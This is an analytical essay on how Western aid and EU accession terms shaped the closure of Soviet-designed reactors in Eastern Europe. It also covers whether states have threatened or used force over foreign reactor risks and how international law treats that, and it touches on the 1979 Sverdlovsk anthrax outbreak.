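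Western governments feared that years of radiation had made the steel vessel of Kozloduy 1 too brittle to survive sudden cooling. The G7 ambassadors asked Bulgaria to do more tests before restarting the reactor, but Bulgaria restarted it on 4 October 1995. The European Commission then offered about 10.9 million ECU to pay for tests and replacement fuel, and in May 1996 Bulgaria shut the reactor down so contractors could cut samples from the vessel. The steel was in better condition than many experts had predicted, although French and German safety institutes still considered the reactor deficient in other ways. Bulgaria reconnected it in January 1997. In March 1998 the government confirmed that it would not keep to the 1993 dates, and the EBRD agreed to a delay the following month.

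The Commission had more success paying for a single step it could check than the bank had with a promise about a date several years away. The test result also suggests that Bulgarian engineers had some reason to think the donors were exaggerating the danger.

Slovakia refused to make the promise. It had two high-risk reactors at Bohunice and several unfinished ones of a newer model at Mochovce. In 1995 the EBRD agreed in principle to lend 412.5 million Deutschmarks towards completing two of the Mochovce reactors. The loan's six conditions included closing the two high-risk reactors by 2000 and raising electricity prices. Slovakia withdrew its request at the last minute. Within months a Czech-Russian consortium had offered to finish Mochovce for about a third less, with $150 million in Russian finance. The bank's terms were much easier to refuse when another supplier was ready to do the work.

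In 1993 Lithuania got 88.1 per cent of its electricity from two RBMKs at Ignalina, the highest dependence on nuclear power in the world. Its independence movement had denounced the plant in the late 1980s as a symbol of Soviet domination. After independence, the plant spared the country from buying more Russian oil and gas, which Moscow had already cut off once. In February 1994 Lithuania accepted 33 million ECU from the Nuclear Safety Account and agreed to close each reactor once its pressure tubes needed replacing. It also agreed to run Unit 1 after June 1998 only if its own regulator granted a new licence. In 1997 an international panel criticised both the regulator and the plant's managers for not fully understanding their responsibilities. The regulator let Unit 1 restart in July 1999.

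Russia did not promise to close any reactors. In 1995 it accepted $79 million for short-term work at the Kola, Leningrad and Novovoronezh plants, on condition that it carried out safety analyses and licensed the reactors for limited periods. The EBRD concluded in 1998 that the Russian regulator did not feel bound by these terms. Van Oudenaren thinks the aid was too small for Russia's needs to give the donors real leverage.

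Fear of weapons also hindered safety work. In January 1999 the United States imposed sanctions on the institute that had designed the RBMK, because it had given Iran sensitive missile or nuclear assistance. The Department of Energy then had to suspend about $2 million of safety contracts with the institute, and a safety assessment of one reactor at Kursk stalled.

Ukraine signed an agreement with the G7 in 1995 to close Chernobyl by 2000. The agreement mentioned about $2.3 billion in expected loans and grants but did not commit the donors to specific sums. Ukraine closed Unit 1 in 1996 because it could not afford to replace worn parts. In 1999 the first deputy energy minister told GAO that he would advise against closing the last reactor unless the money came. The plant's director also opposed closure, since most of his 6,000 workers would lose their jobs. Engineers needed a new heating plant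 before the shutdown, but the local fire department was delaying the permits because the power station owed it money. American laboratory officials said the station's managers were in no hurry to resolve the dispute because they did not want the station to close. Ukraine nevertheless shut the last reactor on 15 December 2000.

In 1995, by contrast, Armenia restarted a VVER-440/230 that the Soviet government had shut down after the 1988 earthquake. It later agreed to close the reactor in 2004, and the EBRD considered lending about $70 million for a gas-fired replacement, but the reactor kept running.

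### Why repairs kept old reactors running

Repairs made owners less willing to close reactors, because they wanted to recover what they had spent. Bulgaria's repair programme for its four oldest reactors, at Kozloduy, cost 125.1 million ECU. Foreign donors paid 67.3 million, and the state company that ran the plant paid the other 57.8 million. The company then became reluctant to close the reactors after only a few years. Slovakia spent an estimated $180 million on the second upgrade of Bohunice's two oldest reactors, and managers there said unofficially that they would have to run them past the planned closure dates of 2003 and 2005 to recover the investment.

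A repaired reactor is easier to license, less likely to break down, and still much cheaper than a new power station. Each extra year of running is therefore worth more to the owner than it was before the repairs, which is a reason to keep the reactor open. The money already spent shouldn't in itself affect the decision, because closing the reactor doesn't bring that money back.

The donors had also given up much of their leverage by paying early. They spent the Nuclear Safety Account's grants quickly to get urgent repairs done, and Van Oudenaren points out that this left them no later instalments to withhold when a government broke its word.

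Donors also found it hard to pay only for short-term safety. In 1993 the chairman of the American nuclear regulator said it was hard to draw a line between urgent repairs and improvements that encouraged owners to plan for the long term. The Department of Energy later planned to spend about $8.5 million on better maintenance at RBMK plants and insisted that this would not extend the plants' lives. GAO replied in 1996 that repairing any part a plant relied on would help keep it running. In June 1999 the department refused to replace a main steam isolation valve at a Russian VVER-440/230 because the new part might prolong the reactor's operation.

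A month earlier, Russia's economy minister had written to a representative of the German chancellor, thanking the donors for helping Russia to modernise its plants, including the highest-risk ones. The letter made clear that Russia did not intend to close any of them. According to the American coordinator, the countries running these reactors had never accepted that the aid was only a temporary measure until the reactors closed, and the donors realised only later that it might help keep them open.

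### What the prospect of EU membership achieved

In 1999, EU governments were deciding which countries to invite to accession talks due to start in early 2000, and they would not invite any country that ran high-risk reactors without a plan to close them. After resisting this demand for years, Lithuania and Slovakia gave closure dates in September and Bulgaria did so in late November.

The 1998 election, in which voters removed a strongly pro-nuclear government, may partly explain Slovakia's change of mind. Bulgaria is a clearer test because its government did not change that year. Prime Minister Ivan Kostov had dismissed the Commission's demand for a timetable as a "meaningless diktat", but he accepted a timetable when the invitation depended on it.

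Aid had also grown. The EU promised Bulgaria 200 million euros to help dismantle the old reactors, more than eight times the 1993 grant, and Euratom lent 212.5 million euros to modernise two newer ones. Lithuania collected pledges of more than 215 million euros in June 2000. The EU combined this larger, conditional aid with the threat to withhold membership, so their effects are hard to separate. Van Oudenaren thinks the money mainly helped governments carry out promises they had made to gain membership. The timing supports him, since all three countries gave in within about three months of one another, just before the invitations.

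| Reactors | Earlier closure terms | Date set during accession, 1999–2000 | Actual closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 (Bulgaria) | End of 1997 | By 2003 | 31 December 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 (Bulgaria) | End of 1998 | By 2006 | 31 December 2006 |
| Bohunice 1 (Slovakia) | 2000, refused | 2006 | 31 December 2006 |
| Bohunice 2 (Slovakia) | 2000, refused | 2008 | 31 December 2008 |
| Ignalina 1 (Lithuania) | Mid-1998 unless relicensed | By 2005 | 31 December 2004 |
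| Ignalina 2 (Lithuania) | When its pressure tubes needed replacing | 2009, the Commission's deadline | 31 December 2009 |
| Chernobyl 3 (Ukraine) | 2000 | None, not a candidate | 15 December 2000 |
| Metsamor (Armenia) | 2004 | None, not a candidate | Still running |

Van Oudenaren warned in 2001 that the EU might have little power over a country once it had joined, but he expected Lithuania to join too late for this to matter. Lithuania and Slovakia both joined on 1 May 2004 with their four high-risk reactors still running, and they closed them on time. The accession treaty had made the closure dates legally binding, which probably helped. Bulgaria closed Kozloduy 3 and 4 on the last day of 2006 and joined the EU the next day.

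### The RBMKs still running in Russia

Russia did not want to join the EU, and it has kept its RBMKs running for much longer. Its regulator has extended the licences of all eleven since 2000, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Russia*. It also extended the licences of the VVER-440/230s at Kola and Novovoronezh that the donors had wanted closed. Russia shut its first RBMK, Leningrad 1, in 2018 and the second in 2020. Kursk 1 followed in December 2021 after 45 years, according to Nuclear News' *Unit 1 at Kursk plant is retired* (2021). Lithuania had closed Ignalina 1 after 21 years.

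In January 2026 NucNet, a nuclear news agency, counted seven working RBMKs, all in Russia: Leningrad 3 and 4, Kursk 3 and 4, and Smolensk 1, 2 and 3. The count is probably still right, since World Nuclear Association's *Russia*, with figures for 1 October 2026, mentions no further RBMK closures. The association expects the remaining RBMKs to shut by the mid-2030s.

The reactors' owners are still seeking to run them for longer. A new five-year licence will take Leningrad 4 to 50 years of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *Leningrad 4 given five-year life extension licence*. Bellona, an environmental group, describes similar plans for the units at Kursk and Smolensk. Smolensk 2 received a five-year extension in 2025, and its operator hopes to run it until 2035, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *На Смоленской АЭС успешно завершен ремонт энергоблока №2 с элементами модернизации*.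 Its graphite core has changed shape with age, and engineers worked to restore the original shape during this year's overhaul.

Kursk 4 may be the next reactor to have its life extended. Its director said that five more years made the most sense for both economic and safety reasons (Telyashev, 2026, *Директор Курской АЭС назвал срок продления работы 4-го энергоблока*). In mid-October the plant still needed the regulator's approval (Kashevarova, 2026, *Директор Курской АЭС рассказал о требованиях к продлению срока службы 4-го блока*). The Russian news site that published Kashevarova's article reported on 29 September that the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had talked with Armenia's prime minister about running the Armenian plant until 2036.

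### Was aid without closure a reasonable second best?

Van Oudenaren thinks the best outcome would have been the closure of every high-risk plant by 1997 or 1998. He argues that the second best was what happened in Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania, where donors gave immediate safety help to governments that would not close their reactors and kept pressing them to do so. He thinks the West made the worst choice in Armenia and Ukraine, where it insisted on early closure without rewards or penalties strong enough to achieve it, and gave little immediate help.

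Safety experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the IAEA told GAO that the aid had encouraged owners to keep running flawed reactors. If so, it may have increased the total danger even while it made each year safer. Suppose a reactor would run for $T$ more years without aid and for $T + E$ years with it, and that aid cuts its yearly chance of an accident by a fraction $f$. Aid then reduces the expected number of accidents only if

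$$(1-f)(T+E) < T, \quad \text{or} \quad f > \frac{E}{T+E}.$$

Kozloduy 3 and 4 were due to close 5.5 years after the mid-1993 grant, as promised, but they ran for 13.5 years after it. If aid caused all eight extra years, it had to cut the yearly risk by at least 59 per cent to lower the total risk. If it caused only two of them, a cut of 15 per cent would have been enough. Both figures assume that the risk does not rise as a reactor ages.

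Nobody measured $f$, so the argument depends mostly on how many of the extra years the aid caused. Bulgaria restarted Kozloduy 1 and 2 in late 1992, before it received the grant, and Armenia brought back a closed reactor without one. Governments that needed the electricity would probably have run most of these reactors for years without the aid. Van Oudenaren's case is therefore fairly strong for the three countries that joined the EU, where the aid made the reactors safer before they closed.

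His account of Ukraine is less convincing. American agencies had spent about $145 million there by September 1999, which is hard to call little help, although much of it went to plants other than Chernobyl. Ukraine also closed Chernobyl on time, as promised, while Bulgaria did not close its reactors on time under its 1993 agreement.

The aid closed no reactors in Russia, but it was probably not the main reason they kept running. Rosatom expects Leningrad 4 to produce about 40 billion kilowatt-hours in its five extra years, according to Kommersant's *Ростехнадзор продлил работу энергоблока № 4 Ленинградской АЭС до 2030 года*. Even at one American cent per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth $400 million, more than twelve times the $32 million the Leningrad plant received for all four of its RBMKs. Russia had good reason to keep such a reactor running without Western help, so by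 refusing parts such as the steam valve, the donors were more likely to make it less safe than to close it.

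## Has any state used or threatened force over a foreign accident risk, and would the law allow it?

No government appears to have attacked another country's reactor because it thought the reactor was unsafe. The United States came closest to threatening to do so, over a plant that Cuba never finished. Britain once bombed a foreign ship to limit an oil spill, but the ship had already run aground and salvage had failed.

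### Cuba's reactors and the "act of aggression"

In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed to build two VVER-440 reactors at Juragua, on Cuba's south coast, about 180 miles from Key West, Florida. Work began around 1983. Cuba depended on imported oil and expected the first reactor to supply more than 15 per cent of its electricity.

American officials worried about both accidents and weapons. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton said he doubted Cuba could run the plant safely. He also objected that Cuba had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean.

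GAO described safety concerns about the Cuban reactors to Congress in August 1995. Their model was newer than the VVER-440/230 and had a full containment, which the old reactors at Kozloduy lacked. But the upper part of the containment could withstand only 7 pounds of pressure per square inch, compared with about 32 for its other parts and about 50 throughout an American one. If steam from a severe accident bypassed the system meant to condense it, the upper part could break. A Cuban technician who had emigrated said that 10 to 15 per cent of some 5,000 welds that inspectors had approved were defective. Government scientists calculated that summer winds could carry fallout over Florida and as far as Texas in about four days, and that winter winds could carry it to Washington.

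Much of this was hard to check. American regulators found the former workers knowledgeable but could not verify their claims, and Cuba never answered GAO's questions or its request to visit. GAO's best recent view of the site came from film shot by an American television crew. Congress then got some of the engineering wrong in the findings it wrote into law. *Withholding of foreign assistance from countries supporting Juragua nuclear plant in Cuba* (2003), the part of the U.S. Code where they appear, gives normal atmospheric pressure as 32 pounds per square inch. It is actually about 15, and 32 was the pressure GAO gave for the stronger parts of the containment.

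Those findings are in the Helms-Burton Act, which Clinton signed in March 1996, weeks after Cuban fighters shot down two civilian planes flown by an exile group. In the Act's best-known passage on the plant, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, Congress said the President should make clear to Cuba that completing and operating any nuclear power facility "will be considered an act of aggression" and met with "an appropriate response".

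The threat was weaker than it sounds. Congress worded it as a "sense of the Congress", a formal opinion that binds nobody, and did not authorise the President to use force. The same sentence applied to any Cuban manoeuvre that set off a mass migration to the United States. Few people would have expected the United States to bomb Cuba over a migration, so "an appropriate response" cannot have meant bombing in every case. It could still have meant bombing in the case of the reactor, and the vagueness may have been deliberate.

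Congress required the President to cut a country's American aid by whatever amount that country spent on finishing Juragua. GAO had heard estimates that the first reactor needed another $300 million, so a Russian loan of that size would have put an equal sum of American aid at risk. But the law exempted aid for urgent humanitarian relief, democratic reform, the move to a market economy and the programme for securing Soviet weapons, which were among the main things the United States was paying for in Russia.

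The United States was less strict about safety help. From 1981 to 1995 it withheld about $2 million from the IAEA that would otherwise have paid for technical assistance to Cuba, but its officials told GAO that they did not object to the IAEA's safety work there. The IAEA approved about $680,000 for the safety of the Cuban reactors between 1991 and 1998, and had spent less than half of it when GAO reported. In the same decade the United States spent far more on the safety of Soviet-designed reactors elsewhere, including types that its own experts thought much worse. Reactor design can't explain that difference, but Cuba also had a hostile government, was close to Florida, and had many enemies in Congress.

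Even Cuba's critics asked for measures short of force. Shanahan (1992), in *How Cuba's Nuclear Plants Threaten America*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned of sickness and birth defects in Florida. He wanted a full inspection, an immediate halt to construction, and an end to Russian funding until Cuba accepted international supervision.

Fidel Castro suspended construction two months later, in September 1992, but he did so because Cuba could not meet Russia's financial terms. This was three and a half years before Helms-Burton. The two governments then tried to revive the plant. The Russian atomic energy minister went to Havana in February 1996 to discuss a $750 million deal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Cuba Try to Seal Nuclear Power Plant Deal*, but they could not raise the money. His successor still wanted to finish the reactors in September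 1998, as Kudrik (1998) reported for Bellona. In December 2000 Russian president Vladimir Putin said that Cuba was no longer interested. Castro preferred cheaper sources of energy, and Cuban officials blamed a lack of money, according to the news agency IPS. They had always dismissed the safety doubts as American "political manipulation".

American pressure may have made the money harder to find, since Western engineering companies had business in the United States and Russia received American aid. But Russian ministers kept trying for more than two years after the Act, so the pressure was probably a secondary cause. Cuba never loaded any fuel at Juragua, so nobody can know what an American president would have done about a working reactor there. Cuba joined both nuclear treaties in 2002, when it no longer had a plant to protect.

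### Austria, Lithuania and the plants next door

Austria and Lithuania each tried to stop a neighbour's nuclear plant without offering to pay for an alternative. Austria opposed the Czech plant at Temelín, which has two VVER-1000 reactors and is about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border. Austrians had voted in 1978 not to switch on their own finished nuclear power station.

The United States, a country friendly to Austria, was helping to build the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín. In March 1994 the American export credit agency guaranteed a $317 million loan for Westinghouse's work there. According to GAO, the Austrian government objected on safety grounds, while American officials saw a chance to make the reactors safer and win more than $330 million in exports.

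As the first reactor neared start-up in the autumn of 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. The Freedom Party, then part of Austria's governing coalition, wanted to veto Czech membership of the EU. In December the two heads of government met in Melk, Austria, with the European Commission as mediator. They agreed on a telephone hotline for incidents, an environmental assessment and a safety review. An agreement in November 2001 added a list of safety measures. In January 2002 about 915,000 Austrians signed a petition for a veto, but the government did not veto Czech membership, and the Czech Republic joined in 2004 with both reactors running.

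The province of Upper Austria also sued the plant's owner in an Austrian court. Under Austrian law, neighbours could seek an injunction against a foreign plant but not against one that Austria had licensed. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that this difference in treatment discriminated against a plant with a valid Czech licence.

The threat of a veto on EU membership had led Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania to agree to close reactors, but it did not close the Czech plant at Temelín. Most EU governments thought Temelín's VVER-1000 reactors were worth upgrading, so Austria was nearly alone in wanting the plant closed. Austria did get notice, information and some extra safety work, which the Czechs could provide while keeping the plant open.

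Lithuania had less success at Astravets, in Belarus, where Rosatom built two modern VVER-1200 reactors about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Lithuania complained that Belarus had never justified the site. In 2019 the members of the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental assessment across borders, agreed that Belarus had not adequately explained why it preferred Astravets to the alternatives. In July 2016 workers let a reactor vessel slip while lifting it. Rosatom insisted the vessel was sound but replaced it.

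In 2017 Lithuania's parliament declared the plant a threat to national security, the environment and public health, and banned its electricity. The ban took effect when the first reactor joined the Belarusian grid in November 2020. Belarus lost a market but still started a second reactor in 2023. The two countries also shared a Soviet-era grid until the Baltic states disconnected from it in February 2025, so Lithuania could refuse to buy Belarusian power more easily than it could stop that power from flowing through its lines.

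Lithuania also wanted to escape a power system run from Moscow, so Belarus and Russia could dismiss its safety complaints as politics. Belarus had not applied to join the EU, so no one could pressure it by threatening to block its membership.

### Bombing the *Torrey Canyon*

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia and carrying about 119,000 tons of crude oil, struck a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The wreck lay in international waters. A Dutch salvage company tried to refloat it, but the ship broke its back on 26 March. Over the next few days British aircraft dropped bombs, aviation fuel and napalm on it to burn the oil left in its tanks.

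Britain's 1967 bombing of the wrecked oil tanker Torrey Canyon is the clearest case of a state using military force against a foreign object to limit an accident. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, later cited it as an example of necessity. The Commission noted that Britain gave no legal justification at the time but stressed the extreme danger and the failure of other methods, and that nobody protested. In 1969 governments agreed on a treaty that lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a shipping casualty that threatens it with serious oil pollution. The coastal state must normally consult the ship's flag state first.

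The bombing is still a weak precedent for a strike on a reactor. Britain hit a wreck on the open sea, and Liberia lost nothing it could still use. The accident had already happened, so Britain did not have to guess whether the ship would leak. Burning oil also destroys at least some of it, whereas bombing a reactor spreads its radioactive material.

### Which reactors have states bombed?

States have bombed several reactors because they feared weapons, and the risk of a radioactive release influenced the timing. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for a bomb. Israel's government said the reactor would start within weeks or months, and that bombing it after that would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad. A government that fears a reactor's owner and wants to avoid fallout therefore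 has a reason to attack early, when it knows least about what the owner intends.

Iraq likewise bombed Iran's Bushehr power station while it was unfinished. Outlook India's *US Strike Near Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant Sparks Fresh Nuclear Safety Fears* reports that Iran's representative at the IAEA dated the attacks to 12 February and 5 March 1985 and 12 July 1986. In 1987 Iran told the agency that it had moved nuclear material to the site and that another attack might have consequences like Chernobyl's.

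In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants but not its Bushehr power plant, which has a Russian reactor and Russian fuel and began supplying electricity in 2011. Grossi (2025) told the Security Council in *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* that Israel also hit the Khondab research reactor, which was under construction and contained no nuclear material. An Israeli military spokesman said on 19 June that Israel had struck Bushehr, but another official soon called the statement a mistake. Rosatom's head had compared a hit on the working reactor to Chernobyl, according to Iran International's *Israel denies Bushehr strike after Russia warns of nuclear catastrophe* (2025).

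Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said that Gulf governments had contacted him directly with their fears. A direct hit on the plant could release a very large amount of radioactivity, and a strike that cut its only two power lines could do the same, because the core might then melt. In the worst case, people several hundred kilometres away might have to leave, shelter indoors or take iodine.

Bushehr was an unattractive target for other reasons too. Russian technicians ran it, and its uranium was enriched to only 4.5 per cent, far below the 60 per cent Iran had produced elsewhere. According to AP's *What to know about Iran’s Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026), it was not attacked in 2025 because it was a running civilian plant. That is plausible, but we can't tell how much fear of fallout contributed.

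The war that began on 28 February 2026 came much closer to the Bushehr reactor. In March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres away, the IAEA confirmed (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). Iran blamed the United States and Israel, but AP could not identify the projectile, and air-defence fragments had caused damage elsewhere in the region. In early April a fragment from another projectile killed a guard in what Grossi called the fourth such incident in recent weeks, and Russia said it was evacuating 198 workers. Reuters (2026) reported that satellite images showed one strike had landed 75 metres from the site's perimeter. The plant was not damaged.

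After a truce collapsed in July, a local Iranian official said that American strikes had hit the perimeter of the Bushehr plant. Grossi said on 10 July that the IAEA had recorded no direct attacks on the plant (RIA Novosti's *МАГАТЭ не фиксирует атак на АЭС "Бушер" в Иране, заявил Гросси* (2026)), and Iran's atomic agency soon said it was intact. On 19 July Iran reported an American strike on Darkhovin, another planned power station. Shafaq News' *IAEA reviews Iranian nuclear site after US strike* (2026) reports the IAEA as saying that Darkhovin was in the very early stages of construction and had held no nuclear material when its inspectors last visited. It also cites an Axios report that President Trump had considered hitting Iranian nuclear sites, including unfinished ones.

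| Reactor | Fuel in the core? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | No | Israel destroyed it |
| Bushehr, Iran, 1985–86 | No | Iraq bombed it three times, by Iran's count |
| Khondab, Iran, June 2025 | No | Israel hit it |
| Bushehr, Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Israel and the United States left it alone |
| Bushehr, Iran, 2026 | Yes | Projectiles landed nearby, and the reactor was undamaged |
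| Darkhovin, Iran, July 2026 | No | Iran reported an American strike |

An exception to the pattern came in January 1991, when American aircraft bombed a small working research reactor at the same Iraqi site as Osirak. But that reactor produced only about 5 megawatts of heat, compared with roughly 3,000 at Bushehr, so it could release far less radioactive material. The near misses of 2026 also suggest that armies will accept some risk of an accident to hit targets close to a power reactor. Bushehr has a navy base and air defences nearby.

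None of these attackers claimed to be preventing an accident. Instead, the danger of fallout gave them a reason not to attack the large working reactor.

### What a state owes its neighbours

International law offers a worried neighbour more before an accident than after one. The no-harm rule requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other states. Accounts of the rule usually start with a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms in the American state of Washington. The two countries went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of that injury. Canada paid compensation, and the smelter kept running under emission controls set by the tribunal.

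In 2001 the International Law Commission extended the idea to harm that has not happened yet. Its draft articles on prevention cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm across a border, including a low probability of disaster, which fits a badly designed reactor. The state where the activity takes place must assess the danger, notify its neighbours, give them up to six months to reply, and consult them if they object. If they still disagree, that state may go ahead but must take their interests into account. The neighbours therefore have a right to be informed and consulted but no veto, which is close to what Austria got over Temelín.

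The articles have never become a treaty, and lawyers disagree about the customary rule behind them. Most read it as a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes every reasonable precaution breaks no law even if its plant explodes. Others have argued that a state should be liable for any serious damage from exceptionally dangerous activities, however careful it was. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, took the first view in 2010 in a case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay. It also held that states must assess the environmental impact of a project that might cause significant harm across a border.

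Chernobyl might have tested the rule, but no state brought a claim. Some governments, including Britain's, reserved the right to do so. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the two main treaties on nuclear liability, and it did not accept the International Court's jurisdiction. Claimants would probably have had to prove carelessness while Soviet officials were still concealing the flaw in the control rods. They would also have had to defend their own decisions to destroy food, which followed contamination limits that differed from country to country. Several of them ran reactors and may not have wanted a precedent that could be used against them after an accident of their own.

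A treaty made a large difference in a smaller case. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Under a 1972 convention, a state is liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, whether or not it is at fault. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981.

Lack of evidence cannot fully explain why no state brought a claim over Chernobyl. By 1992 the IAEA's advisers had published a strong case that the reactor's designers were at fault, and still none did. By then the Soviet successor states were poor, and Western governments were paying to repair their reactors.

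### Can an accident be an armed attack?

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Council could in principle call a dangerous reactor a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members could veto that. A state acting alone would need to show that the reactor amounted to an armed attack.

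On the ordinary reading, the law does not allow a state to use force in self-defence over a foreign accident risk, because an accident is not an armed attack. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their scale and effects distinguish them from lesser ones. A meltdown may have enormous effects, but the reactor's owner has not used force. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the Court also considered whether a missile and a mine had targeted American ships, and an accident does not target anyone. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression refers to the use of armed force by a state, so running a nuclear power station in Cuba would not have met it, despite what Congress said.

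None of the countries that received fallout in 1986 called it an armed attack, though they could have. One could argue that the victim's losses are what matter, since fallout from a reactor could do as much harm as a radiological weapon. Many lawyers also reject the Court's interest in intention, because a soldier who fires at the wrong ship has still attacked it. But a reactor crew trying to make electricity, unlike that soldier, has not fired a weapon. The argument for treating an accident as an attack would be strongest against an owner who knew that its plant was failing and refused all help.

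Timing is a further obstacle. Lawyers who accept self-defence before an attack usually require the threat to be imminent, and often cite the 1841 formula of Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, which requires a need for action so urgent that it leaves no time to deliberate. Israel argued that it could strike Osirak before the threat was imminent because a nuclear weapon would be so destructive. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. A claim based on a possible accident that nobody wants would be weaker than Israel's, which concerned a weapon it expected an enemy to use against it.

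### Would necessity excuse a strike?

Necessity fits better because it does not require an attacker. Under Article 25 of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may be excused for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The action must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the state loses the excuse if it helped cause the situation.

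The International Court applied these conditions in 1997, after Hungary abandoned its part of a dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The Court accepted that a country's natural environment could be an essential interest, and that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain enough to happen. But it found that Hungary's fears were too uncertain and that Hungary had other ways to respond. Accident risks are uncertain by nature, since even a reactor with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year will probably run for decades without one.

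A government planning a strike would therefore struggle to meet the conditions at any stage. Before the owner loads the fuel, the peril is not imminent and there is time for aid, pressure or negotiation. Once the reactor is running, bombing it could cause the release the government fears.

Under Article 26, necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside. The ban on aggression is the standard example, but lawyers disagree about whether every use of force falls under that ban. Roberto Ago, who drafted the Commission's early work on the subject, left open in 1980 whether necessity might excuse limited incursions, including one to neutralise a source of trouble that threatened to spread across a border.

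Suppose a reactor upwind in a neighbouring country is melting down, that country's government has collapsed, and no one there can be reached. The state downwind sends engineers and a few soldiers across the border to restore the cooling pumps. On Ago's more open reading, this might be excusable because it also protects the neighbouring country's people. On the strict reading it remains unlawful, though few governments would be likely to complain. Neither reading would excuse bombing a working plant because its welds appear defective.

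### The rules on attacking nuclear plants

A strike would also have to satisfy the laws of war. Article 56 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even if they are military objectives, when an attack may release radioactivity and cause severe civilian losses. The ban extends to military targets near the plant if hitting them could have the same result, which is relevant to the strikes around Bushehr. The only exception is when the plant gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support, so poor safety would not qualify.

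The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. The United States has long objected to Article 56 and prefers the ordinary rules, under which an attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that customary law requires all states, even those outside the protocol, to take particular care around nuclear power stations. Grossi went further in May 2026, telling the Security Council that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities are unacceptable and that international humanitarian law protects nuclear power plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*.

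He spoke after a drone started a fire in a generator at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. The Council condemned that attack as a "flagrant violation of international law", according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026).

Article 56 protects a power station only when an attack could release something dangerous, so it does not cover an empty reactor such as Osirak or a building site such as Darkhovin. Attackers must still treat such a place as civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. India and Pakistan closed much of this gap between themselves in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of the sites every January and have kept doing so through several crises.

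## How have governments responded to unsafe laboratories abroad?

No government appears to have attacked a foreign laboratory for fear of an accident there, and governments have often struggled to establish whether an accident had happened. In 1986 Swedish instruments showed within a morning that a reactor had failed somewhere, because nothing in nature gives off that mixture of radioactive material. But anthrax and coronaviruses also infect animals and people naturally, so the owner of a leaking laboratory can nearly always offer a natural explanation, which outsiders may need years to test.

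Biosafety means keeping dangerous organisms from escaping by accident, and biosecurity means guarding them against theft and misuse. A foreign government may doubt a laboratory's biosafety or biosecurity, or suspect that it is making weapons.

### Sverdlovsk and the contaminated meat

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), which had 1.2 million people. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin, less often from infected meat, and very rarely by inhaling its spores. They do not pass it to each other.

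People outside the Soviet Union learned of the epidemic from Western newspapers early in 1980. That March, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had banned such weapons since 1975, met in Geneva to review it. American officials charged that the outbreak came from an accident at a military plant that was mass-producing the anthrax bacterium, according to The Moscow Times. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

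Neither side could prove its case, because the convention had no inspectors. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and the United States never filed a complaint. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and gave a fuller account, describing 79 intestinal cases, 17 skin cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had long been asking to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk, heard their account. He and three colleagues thought it was plausible but needed more evidence. The newsletter that carried Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged both governments to open their biological defence laboratories to each other's scientists.

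### Why an accident was evidence of a banned programme

The convention bans biological agents only when they are of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a state may grow anthrax to make a vaccine. Officials at the Sverdlovsk site later claimed that they had been doing this in 1979. The claim was hard to refute from a distance because, as *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* points out, vaccine research can lead to very similar research that supports weapons.

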